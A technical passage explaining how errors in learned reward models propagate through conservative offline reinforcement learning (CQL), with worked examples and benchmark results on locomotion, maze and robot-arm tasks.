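The collapse to 1.8 came from combining this reward model with CQL, not from annotators' mistakes. CQL still scored only 2.1 when a program labelled the segments from the true reward. The learned reward was usable, since IQL scored 87.1 with the simple network and the annotators' labels. CQL did better in five Atari games, where each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. With the learned reward, it scored slightly higher than with the true reward on Pong and Q*bert and came close on Enduro, but it scored only 33.5 on Breakout, compared with 79.9 with the true reward.

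The diffusion model in the last row is a network trained to remove random noise from data. Pang and colleagues treat every step of a preferred segment as a positive example and every step of a rejected one as a negative example. The reward for a step depends on how much better the network removes noise from it when told the step is "preferred" than when told it is "rejected". Pang and colleagues do not know why this works better than Bradley-Terry fitting. The offset may explain part of the gain, because their rewards are never negative, which favours staying upright in tasks where a fall ends the episode. It cannot explain all of it, because CQL's score also rose from 59.5 to 94.9 on the medium-expert HalfCheetah log, where episodes have a fixed length.

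### Simpler alternatives

Weighted imitation copies the logged actions but gives more weight to those that led to better outcomes. In advantage-weighted regression, the version in OPRL's main tests, an action has weight

exp((R − V(s))/T)

where R is the learned return that followed the action, V(s) is the average return from that state, and T is a temperature. With T = 0.5, an action whose return is 1 above average has a weight of 7.4, and one whose return is 1 below average has a weight of 0.14. The method never evaluates an unlogged action, so it needs no penalty. On the hopping robot it scored between 69.0 and 90.6 with learned rewards, on the same scale as the OPRL table. The undetermined scale still matters, because T has to suit the size of the rewards. The Stanford slides describe weighted imitation as a simple baseline, which offline reinforcement learning can improve on by joining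 good parts of different attempts.

An and colleagues dispense with step rewards altogether. They train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, and use it to label pairs from the whole log. The policy then learns to choose actions close to those in the preferred segment. If d₁ and d₂ are the average distances between the policy's actions and those in the preferred and rejected segments, training maximises

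log[exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−λ · d₂))]

With λ = 1, the policy could move away from both segments equally without penalty. A λ below 1 penalizes this and keeps the policy near the logged data, so the method has its own form of conservatism.

With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, this method averaged 78.8 on six locomotion logs. CQL averaged 62.2 with a learned reward and 85.1 with the true one. On two logs of a robotic hand manipulating a pen, the direct method averaged 75.7, while CQL averaged 25.0 with the learned reward and 43.3 with the true one. The direct method needs no reward scale or offset and has no Q-values to overestimate. But its preference predictor extrapolates from a few hundred labels to the rest of the log. An and colleagues also do not model errors in those labels.

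## How a reward error passes through the conservative update

A reward model fitted to a limited number of labels gives some steps the wrong reward. Let the learned reward be

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε(s, a)

where r is the true reward and ε is the reward error. CQL has no term that detects ε. The error enters the Bellman target together with the true reward, and the targets for earlier steps then inherit it.

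The formulas in this section follow from the tabular theory and assume that the penalty acts on the current policy (μ = π) and that every action appears in the log. The worked numbers are calculated from that theory and are not experimental results.

### The error in the estimated value

With the learned reward, the update for a table of values becomes

new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε(s, a) − α · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

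The reward error and the penalty both act as additions to the reward, so they accumulate over time in the same way. Averaging over the policy's actions turns the penalty into −α · D(s), where D is the chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy. It turns the reward error into its average under the policy, ε̄(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ε(s, a). Ignoring sampling error, repeated updates converge to

V̂(s) = V^π(s) + S[ε̄ − α · D]

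where S is again the expected discounted sum over the present step and all later ones under the policy π. With ε = 0 this is the result that Kumar and colleagues prove for exact rewards.

If the learned reward is too high by 0.05 at every step and γ is 0.99, the error adds 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 to the value of every state. Whether the estimate remains a lower bound depends on the penalty, which accumulates over steps in the same way. Suppose α is 1 and the logged data is split evenly between two actions in every state. A policy that takes them 70% and 30% of the time has a divergence of 0.16, so the penalty subtracts 0.16/(1 − 0.99) = 16 and the estimate is 11 too low. A policy that takes them 55% and 45% of the time has a divergence of 0.01, so the penalty subtracts 1 and the estimate is 4 too high.

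The estimate is a lower bound in every state if

α · D(s) ≥ ε̄(s)

in every state. With sampling error, the right-hand side also includes the term c/√n(s) from the earlier theorems. More records shrink that term but leave ε̄ unchanged. If the policy equals the behaviour policy, D is zero and the penalty disappears, but the average reward error need not. No value of α can then restore the bound.

The bound can fail near the behaviour policy even when the errors average zero over the log. Suppose the two equally common actions have errors of +0.05 and −0.05. A policy that takes the first with probability 0.5 + t has an average error of 0.1t and a divergence of 4t². With α = 1, the error exceeds the penalty when t is between 0 and 0.025, because the squared term shrinks faster than the linear one as t approaches 0. The excess is small, at most 0.000625 per step.

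A general limit comes from maximising ε̄ − α · D over all possible policies in a state. The result is at most

mean(ε) + Var(ε)/(4α)

where the mean and variance are taken under the behaviour policy. A larger α reduces the second part, which comes from errors that differ between actions. It has no effect on the first part, which is the error in the value of the logged behaviour itself.

An overestimated value doesn't always lead to a worse policy. If every policy's value is too high by 5, the policies are still ranked correctly. The effect on the policy depends on how the errors differ between the actions it can choose.

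### The exact policy for a single decision

For a single decision in a single state, the penalised objective has an exact solution. CQL maximises

Σ π(a) · r̂(a) − α · (Σ π(a)²/π_β(a) − 1)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to a common constant ν gives

r̂(a) − 2α · π(a)/π_β(a) = ν

Multiplying by π_β(a) and summing over the actions shows that ν equals the mean learned reward minus 2α. Substituting this back gives

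π(a) = π_β(a) · [1 + (r̂(a) − mean(r̂))/(2α)]

The mean is again taken under the behaviour policy. The formula holds as long as no probability is negative, which requires α to be at least half the difference between the mean learned reward and the lowest one. With a smaller α, the probabilities of the lowest-ranked actions become zero and the others have to be recalculated.

The policy's true return is Σ π(a) · r(a). Inserting the solution gives

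true return = mean(r) + Cov(r̂, r)/(2α)

The first term is the behaviour policy's return. The covariance is also taken under the behaviour policy. It is positive if actions with above-average true rewards tend to have above-average learned rewards, when each action is weighted by its frequency in the log.

Take three actions with log frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The behaviour policy earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. Now suppose the reward model gives the third action a reward of 2 instead of 0 and is right about the others. With α = 0.5, the two rewards lead to these policies:

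| Action | Frequency in the log | True reward | Probability with the correct reward | Learned reward | Probability with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.21 |

The policy earns 0.81 when trained with the correct reward but 0.67, less than the behaviour policy, when trained with the wrong one. CQL estimates the second policy's value at 0.995, which is too high because the policy takes the overrated action 21% of the time. This adds 0.42 to the estimate, and the penalty subtracts only 0.095.

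The next table shows the true return for other values of α, including some small enough to reduce an action's probability to zero.

| α | True return with the correct reward | True return with the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.417 |
| 0.2 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.7055 | 0.6985 |

With a weak penalty, the policy always takes the overrated action and earns nothing. A stronger penalty prevents most of this loss, but the return approaches 0.70 without exceeding it. The same penalty also prevents most of the improvement that the correct reward would have allowed.

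### When a wrong reward still leads to an improvement

Since r̂ = r + ε, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r̂, r) = Var(r) + Cov(ε, r)

The policy does worse than the logged behaviour only if the errors favour bad actions strongly enough to outweigh the variance of the true reward. In the example, Var(r) is 0.11 and an error of size e on the third action contributes −0.07e, so the policy does worse when e exceeds 1.57.

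An error can rank the worst action highest and still be below this point. If the learned reward of the third action is 1.2, a learner with a very small α always takes that action and earns 0. But the covariance is still positive, at 0.026, so at α = 0.5 the policy earns 0.726. The best return is about 0.78, at α = 0.16. Here conservatism turns a harmful error into an improvement because it stops the policy from concentrating on the action with the highest learned reward. Once α is large enough for the formula to apply, raising it further changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign.

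Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee for tasks with many states. They consider a learned or hand-written reward whose correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive over the behaviour of some base policy. Let g be the gain in learned reward over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of the learned reward. Let X be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Both gains are discounted averages per step. Then

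gain in true reward ≥ σ_r · [g − √((1 − ρ²) · X)]/ρ

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. With a single decision, X is the same as D. When the third action has a learned reward of 1.2, ρ is 0.29 and the bound guarantees a gain of 0.013 at α = 0.5, half of the actual gain of 0.026. When its learned reward is 2, the correlation is negative and the theorem does not apply.

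Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their guarantee is

gain in true reward ≥ σ_r · [ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(X − g²)]

In the single-decision solution, the ratio π/π_β changes in proportion to the learned reward, so X = g² and the second term vanishes. The remaining term, σ_r · ρ · g, equals the actual gain. In this simple case, the correlation ρ over the logged behaviour therefore determines on its own whether CQL helps or harms. A developer could estimate this correlation by having experts check a random sample of logged steps.

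### Noise and systematic error

Independent noise in individual rewards averages out over many records, as the earlier sampling bounds assume. Its expected covariance with the true reward in the single-decision formula is zero because the two are unrelated. If α is large enough for the formula to apply, the noise doesn't change the expected true return, but it makes the return vary more between logs. It still inflates the estimated value, because the policy shifts towards actions whose errors happen to be positive. If all the true rewards are equal, the excess equals the limit given earlier, mean(ε) + Var(ε)/(4α).

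Averaging over more records does not reduce a reward model's error if the model labeled those records. In the earlier survival example, the average of 100 independent rewards had a standard deviation of 0.098. If a model learns the treatment's reward from those 100 records and the developer uses it to label 10,000 more, all 10,000 receive the same reward, with the same error. The standard deviation therefore remains 0.098 instead of falling to 0.0098. The extra records still improve the estimates of what happens next.

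Systematic error doesn't shrink even with more labels if they all share the same fault. Its effect on the policy follows from the fact that CQL maximises the learned return minus the penalty, and the behaviour policy pays no penalty. Let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of reward errors that a policy collects. Ignoring sampling error, the policy π* that CQL selects then satisfies

J(π*) ≥ J(π_β) + α/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)] − (B(π*) − B(π_β))

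where J is the true return. The loss depends on how much more error the new policy collects than the old one. An error that both policies collect equally cancels out.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for setting all missing rewards to zero, which they assume is the lowest possible reward. Let r be the true reward for a given state and action, and f the fraction of its records that have a true label. The average reward after filling in the zeros is f · r, so the systematic error is −(1 − f) · r.

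The damage depends on whether f, the fraction of records with labels, varies between actions. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and labels on 10% of its records, and another has a true reward of 0.5 and labels on half of its records. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.25, so the worse action looks better. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change this. But if f is 10% everywhere, every average reward is a tenth of its true value and the ranking stays the same. In Yu and colleagues' bound, the reward bias then causes no loss as long as the new policy improves on the old one.

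Adding unlabelled records lowers the sampling error in the bound but can raise the bias, because f falls. The trade-off depends on the task's horizon, since the bias grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) and the sampling error grows with its square. At γ = 0.99 these factors are 100 and about 10,000. Extra data can therefore help in long-horizon tasks even when its rewards are wrong, but only if there is enough of it to reduce the sampling error substantially.

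### Errors on rare and common actions

In the single-decision formula, an error of size e on an action with log frequency p changes the true return by

p · e · (r(a) − mean(r))/(2α)

The same error does less harm when the action is rare in the log. With α = 1, the harm from the error of +2 on the third action is 0.07. It would be less than 0.001 if that action made up 0.1% of the log instead of 10%.

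The learned reward determines how many times more often the policy takes an action than the log does, rather than the action's probability itself. With α = 0.5, an action that makes up 10% of the log needs a learned reward 4 points above the mean to take up half of the policy. An action that makes up 0.1% of the log needs a reward 499 points above the mean for the same share. This helps protect against reward errors on rare behaviour, for which reward models often have the fewest examples. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour and still have very large errors where that policy seldom goes. Liu, Sun and Zheng find that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low at state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

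Common actions don't have this protection. Suppose the reward model gives a reward of 0 instead of 1 to the first action in the example, which is the best and most common, and is right about the other two. At α = 0.5, the true return is then 0.66. This error is half the size of the error on the third action, but it does slightly more harm. Such errors can happen because the labels may miss even common actions.

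### Changes of scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c would not matter to an ordinary learner, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same amount. It matters to CQL because the penalty does not change with it. The objective becomes

c · J(π) − α/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)] = c · [J(π) − (α/c)/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)]]

The factor c in front does not change which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by c.

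In the three-action example, if all the learned rewards are ten times too large and α stays at 0.5, the policy is the one for α = 0.05 in the table of returns. The true return rises from 0.81 to 1 if the actions are ranked correctly, but falls from 0.67 to 0 if the third action is overrated. A scale error changes how conservative the learner is without changing how the reward model ranks the actions. Filling in zeros with f = 10% everywhere makes the learner more conservative, since it acts like multiplying α by 10.

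Preference labels do not fix the scale of the learned reward, so a value of α tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

The equivalence is exact only when the penalty acts on the current policy. In CQL(H), the version with the log-sum-exp, multiplying the Q-values by c also concentrates the penalty on the highest ones. To get the same policy, the developer would have to multiply both α and the temperature τ by c. Adjusting α automatically doesn't remove the dependence on scale, because multiplying the rewards by 10 then has the same effect as dividing both the target gap b and the temperature by 10.

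*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts α by a different rule, which includes the policy's average Q-value divided by its average absolute Q-value. This ratio stays the same if all the Q-values are multiplied by ten. But the rule also includes the CQL penalty and the squared change in average Q-value, which both depend on the scale of the Q-values.

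### Constant offsets

A constant k added to every reward cancels out of the single-decision formula, because it raises r̂(a) and the mean equally. In a task that never ends, it adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. The CQL penalty depends only on differences between Q-values, so it does not change. The constant error of 0.05 per step at the start of this section therefore makes every value 5 too high but leaves the best policy unchanged.

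When episodes can end early, an offset in the learned reward can lead a robot to avoid its goal. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.02 to every reward makes finishing at once worth 1.02 and waiting forever worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the robot gets a higher return under the learned reward by never reaching the goal. The penalty discourages waiting only to the extent that waiting is uncommon in the log.

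The effect of a constant reward offset also depends on how the program treats the end of an episode. Ni and colleagues distinguish termination, after which all rewards are zero, from truncation, in which recording stops at a time limit but the task could have continued. After a truncation, the target can still include the value of the next state, in which case a constant offset stays harmless. If the program treats a truncation as a termination, it drops the offset's later contributions from the target and can distort the comparison between actions.

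In neural networks, offsets can affect the result in other ways too. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports tests of CQL, trained on 10,000 logged steps, that varied only a constant added to every reward. Positive constants generally improved performance, but the best size depended on the task. Adding 1 worked better than adding 8 on the medium log for the hopping robot, while adding 50 worked better than adding 8 on the medium log for the walking robot.

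Part of the effect may arise because both robots' episodes end when they fall, so a positive offset rewards staying upright. The network's starting values could also contribute. A new network usually predicts values near zero, while an offset of 8 at γ = 0.99 raises the true values by 800. Training raises the values of logged actions towards their targets, but the values of unlogged actions may lag behind. The offset would then act as extra conservatism, which cannot happen in a fully converged table.

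### What changes with many states

With many states, the single-decision formula still holds within each state, but the learned reward in it is replaced by the learned reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ · E[V̂(s′)]

π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · [1 + (q(s, a) − mean(q))/(2α)]

Here V̂ is the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve from the next state. An action with an accurate reward can now look too good because it leads to a state where the reward is wrong. The true return also no longer depends on a single covariance, because changing the policy changes which states it visits.

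This weakens the protection against rare behaviour. CQL penalizes the policy for choosing rare actions in a given state, but it has no separate penalty for being in a rare state. Suppose an action leads to an unusual state that lasts for the rest of the episode, and its probability at each step is 0.1% in the logged behaviour and 1% under the policy. Over 100 steps, the probability of reaching the state rises from 10% to 63%. If the policy then matches the logged behaviour in that state, the divergence there is zero, so any reward error in the state counts in full and affects most episodes.

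Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities alone fail to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward over many states. Their guarantee requires a penalty on the occupancy measure, which also includes how often the policy visits each state. The two penalties are equivalent in tasks with a single decision.

They compared the two in a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policies learned by interacting with the simulator, so this was not a test of CQL. However, the penalty on action probabilities was also a chi-squared divergence. The next table shows the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

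| Method | Insulin treatment | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 | −2,280 |
| No penalty | −599,000 | −57,380 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −74,800 | −1,290 |
| Penalty on state and action occupancy | −47,600 | −1,150 |

In the insulin task, the penalty on action probabilities prevented nearly all the harm but produced no improvement, as in the three-action example with a negative covariance. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that policies with similar insulin doses could lead to very different glucose levels over time. In the traffic task, the same kind of penalty was enough to improve on the base policy. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly small changes in action lead to unfamiliar states.

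Small reward errors can also have large consequences when the log covers only some of the actions. In the earlier counterexample by Liu, Snyder and Wei, the immediate rewards of the two possible first actions differ on average by a small amount Δ, and the action with the higher reward leads to the branch where the logged behaviour earns 1 instead of 0. If a systematic error larger than Δ reverses the order of the two rewards, a learner that relies on them takes the wrong branch and loses about 1.

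### What changes with neural networks

The formulas give each state and action its own value, so an error at one logged action directly changes only the value of that action and of the steps leading to it. In a network, the error also changes the values of similar actions. In the earlier example with a single weight, the logged action had the value w and the unlogged one 1.2w. If an error in the learned reward raises the logged action's target by 0.2, w rises by 0.2 and the value of the unlogged action rises by 0.24, even though CQL never looks up a reward for the unlogged action.

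Sharing weights can also reduce errors. If a reward model mistakenly gives one step a high reward but scores many similar steps correctly, a network may average their values and partly remove the error. It can't remove an error that all the similar steps share. The condition on α in Kumar and colleagues' results for networks covers only errors in fitting the logged rewards. A network that perfectly fits a wrong reward satisfies this condition and still has the wrong values.

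The exact probabilities do not apply to the usual training program either, because it uses the log-sum-exp penalty and, with continuous actions, sampling and an actor rewarded for randomness. The three-action calculation can therefore predict the direction of the effect that changing α or the reward should have, but not the score of a trained policy.

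## What happens when the reward labels carry no correct information

Reversing the reward's sign should make CQL do worse than the logged behaviour. In the earlier three-action example, negating every reward changes the covariance with the true reward from 0.11 to −0.11. At α = 0.5 the policy then earns 0.59, while the logged behaviour earns 0.70. That example involves only one decision. In tasks with many steps, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that some offline algorithms learn good policies from negated rewards, and even from rewards of zero at every step.

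The experiments kept the logged states and actions but replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They covered five algorithms, including CQL, on 15 D4RL logs and 15 logs from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

One of the most surprising results came from the medium log for the hopping robot, where the logged behaviour scores 44.3. The true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward. Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), a pessimistic actor-critic method, scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zeros, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 with negated rewards. The zeros contained no information that falling is bad, yet ATAC's robot stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, while the logged runs lasted 457 steps on average.

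### Why staying within coverage can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute this result to the combination of the algorithm and the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to whatever the log doesn't cover, so it favours policies that can stay within the logged data for a long time. They call this tendency a survival instinct. In the hopping robot's log, recording stops when the robot falls, so longer runs are also better ones.

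Suppose a learner assigns a reward of −1 to every step after it leaves the log's coverage. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return from the moment it leaves is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

| Behaviour | Value if logged rewards are 0 | Value if logged rewards are −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves coverage after 10 steps | −90.4 | −95.2 |
| Leaves coverage after 500 steps | −0.7 | −50.3 |
| Never leaves | 0 | −50 |

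Staying is best in both columns, even though every logged step in the second column has a negative reward. So the wrong reward mainly affects the choice between policies that stay within coverage. If the log also contained full-length runs of a robot standing still, negated rewards would favour standing still over hopping forward.

Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the return under the wrong reward without ever reaching a state-action pair that is missing from the log. The log has positive data bias if, for every wrong reward in a given set, all near-best solutions to this problem also have a high true return. If the worst of these solutions has a true return ε below that of the best policy, the degree of bias is 1/ε. Li and colleagues prove that when the log also covers the best policy's actions, the learned policy is close to the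 best one and rarely reaches unlogged states.

A log from an optimal policy has infinite positive bias, because staying within its coverage means behaving optimally. A log of poor behaviour can also have positive bias if the bad runs end early. A log from an expert who very occasionally makes terrible choices may lack positive bias, because it covers those choices too. The bias can also favour behaviour the developer doesn't want. Li and colleagues warn that an offline learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them.

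How a log marks the end of an episode also matters. If the log records a fall as a terminal state, the program treats the fall as a permanent outcome within coverage, so a robot could stay within coverage by falling. Li and colleagues therefore removed the final step of every fall when they trained with wrong rewards. A ventilation log would raise the same problem. Recovery and death both end the treatment, and if the program treats both as terminal, pessimism alone does not make it favor recovery over death.

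### CQL on logs without falls

Li and colleagues proved that nine algorithms, including ATAC, have the kind of pessimism their theorem requires. CQL is not one of them. Li and colleagues' constraint depends on whether an action appears in the log at all, while CQL's penalty depends on how often it appears. If every reward is zero, the return drops out of CQL's tabular objective, leaving only the penalty for departing from the log. In theory, CQL therefore copies the logged behaviour, including its mistakes, for any positive α.

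HalfCheetah is a clean test because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so there are no falls to remove. The next table gives CQL's scores and, in the last two columns, the penalty weights used for the scores with true and negated rewards.

| Log | Plain imitation | True | Zeros | Random | Negated | α, true | α, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9 | 30.7 | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
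| Medium | 42.2 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Medium-replay | 35.9 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Medium-expert | 67.9 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |

With all rewards set to zero, CQL scored within two points of plain imitation on four of the five logs. On the medium-expert log, it scored higher than both imitation and CQL with the true reward. Negated rewards lowered the score most on that log, to 42.4. This is close to the medium policy's score, so CQL probably learned to copy the slower half of the log.

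The way the penalty weights were chosen makes these results look better than a real user could expect. For each log and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, ran the trained policies in the simulator, and kept the value with the highest true score. For negated rewards, they kept the heaviest penalty on all five logs, which leaves the reward little influence. A user who doesn't know that the reward is negated has no such scores. On three of the logs, the best α for a correct reward was 0.1, which would give little protection against a negated one.

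### The effect of removing the final steps

For the hopping and walking robots, the wrong-reward runs changed the rewards and also left out the final steps of falls. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained with the true reward after removing those steps. The last column shows the results, and the table includes implicit Q-learning (IQL) for comparison.

| Log | Method | True | Zeros | Random | Negated | True, final steps removed |
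|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Hopping, expert | CQL | 101.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 | 0.6 |
| | ATAC | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 | 111.4 |
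| | IQL | 110.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 24.3 |
| Walking, medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| | IQL | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 | 39.3 |

On the walking robot's medium log, a policy trained with CQL stays up for 991 steps with the true reward and 105 with zero rewards. With the true reward but the final steps removed from the log, it stays up for 130, so removing those steps is enough to produce almost the whole drop. The zeros may also do harm of their own, but a policy that already falls after 130 steps can't get much worse.

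Removing a few records can be enough to make CQL fail. Runs in the hopping robot's expert log last 973 steps on average, so falls are rare, yet removing their final steps cut CQL's score from 101.2 to 0.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the target network becomes less stable without terminal steps, whose targets contain only a reward. Overestimated Q-values may also contribute. Without the final step, the step before it leads to a state from which the log records no action. The Bellman target still uses a Q-value from that state, but neither the Bellman error nor CQL's penalty is applied there, so an overestimate can persist. These states also come just before a fall, when a mistake does the most harm.

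ATAC's scores barely change without the final steps, so its results show the effect of wrong rewards more accurately. On the medium-replay log, negating the rewards cut its score from 99.4 to 48.1. That log mixes the behaviour of many policies, so a learner can stay within coverage in many ways, some of them poor. A more varied log can therefore make a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward, although it also allows a better policy when the reward is right.

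The Meta-World logs have a positive bias because of how attempts end. Each log holds 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with added noise. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that success ends an attempt, while a failed attempt stops at a limit of 500 steps. Success then counts as a permanent outcome that the data cover, while failure leads outside the data. Averaged over the 15 tasks, CQL succeeded in 48% of trials with true rewards and 42% to 43% with wrong ones. Plain imitation succeeded in 71%, so CQL made poor use of the logs with any reward, and its small average drop is weak evidence of robustness. Some tasks also had much larger drops. On the door-opening task, CQL's success rate fell from 82% to 7% with zero rewards. ATAC averaged 73% with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones.

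### Constant rewards and weighted imitation

Shin and colleagues had already run a simpler test in their work on learned rewards. They replaced every reward in a log with zero, or with the log's average reward, and trained policies by advantage-weighted regression, the form of weighted imitation described earlier. The next table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs. The tasks use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

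| Log | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| Hopping robot, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopping robot, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

With zero rewards, every logged action has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the method becomes plain imitation. Performance drops little when the logged behaviour already suits the task. In the mazes, the logged robot travels between random points, so copying it does not lead to the one particular place the task requires.

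A constant reward can still carry information if episodes differ in length, as in the earlier examples of offsets. Here a positive constant favors actions that kept the robot upright. Using the average reward as every label did better than using zero on all five logs for the hopping robot. Neither was consistently better for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early.

The expert row is weak evidence that rewards are unnecessary, because the method did badly on expert data with any reward. Even with the true reward, the policy trained on that data earned only half as much as the one trained on the medium log.

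### Extra data with zero rewards

Yu and colleagues tested a milder case with CQL, in which a small part of the log keeps its true rewards and all other rewards are set to zero. Adding the unlabelled records can reduce sampling error and widen coverage, and these benefits may outweigh the reward bias from the zeros. In tests on the hopping robot, they combined 10,000 labelled steps with about a million unlabelled ones.

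| Labelled steps | Extra steps | Labelled only | Extra with zeros | Extra with true rewards | Selected extra with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 | 106.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 | 33.2 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 | 108.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
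| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 | 101.2 |

Adding steps with zero rewards helped in five of the seven cases. In the most striking case, the labelled steps were medium quality and the added steps were expert. The rewards favoured the worse behaviour, because the medium steps kept their positive rewards and almost all the expert steps received zero. CQL still scored 106.7, compared with 28.7 from the labelled steps alone. About 99% of the combined log is expert behaviour, and CQL's penalty keeps the policy close to it.

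The two failures have different causes. Adding medium steps to expert ones lowered the score by about the same amount with true rewards as with zeros, so the added behaviour caused the drop. Adding random steps to medium ones raised the score to 38.9 with true rewards but lowered it to 9.9 with zeros, so the labels caused that drop. Yu and colleagues explain that the medium steps already provided reasonable coverage. The random steps added little useful data, and their zeros still biased the rewards.

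The last column shows a remedy called conservative data sharing, which adds an extra step only if the step's CQL value exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in the labelled data. This keeps the combined log closer to the behaviour the policy needs, and removed most of the damage in the worst case.

In some tests, labelling missing rewards as zero even worked better than predicting them with a learned model. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, CQL scored 17.2 with 10,000 labelled expert steps alone and 82.7 after zero-labelled data was added. When a model trained on the labelled steps predicted the missing rewards instead, CQL scored 0. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model generalised poorly from so few labels. They also point out that a reward model can overrate an action, which the policy then learns to choose, while a zero label cannot if zero is the lowest possible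 reward.

Suppose a new policy raises the frequency of some state-action pair from 10% to 30%. If the true reward is 0.5 and the label is 0, the labels understate the gain from this change by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per step. If a model predicts a reward of 1.0 instead, the prediction overstates the gain by the same amount.

In one set of experiments, where a robot's log covered several tasks, Yu and colleagues found that around 60% of the extra data succeeded at the task in question, so zero was the wrong label for more than half of it. This rules out the explanation that the zeros worked in these experiments because most of the extra data were failures, which do earn zero.

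### Judging a learned reward by the policy it produces

A common way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy with it and compare the score with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the scores are close, the reward model may be accurate, or the log may lead to that score with almost any reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training the same algorithm with wrong rewards as well. They also turn the results into an estimate of positive data bias:

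J*/max(J* − J_min, 0)

The estimated bias is J*/(J* − J_min), where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_min is the lowest return among the policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100 on the D4RL scale, the hopping robot's medium log has an estimated bias of 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8 with ATAC and 100/(100 − 36.9) = 1.6 with CQL. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the log, so a developer who plans to use CQL should run the test with CQL.

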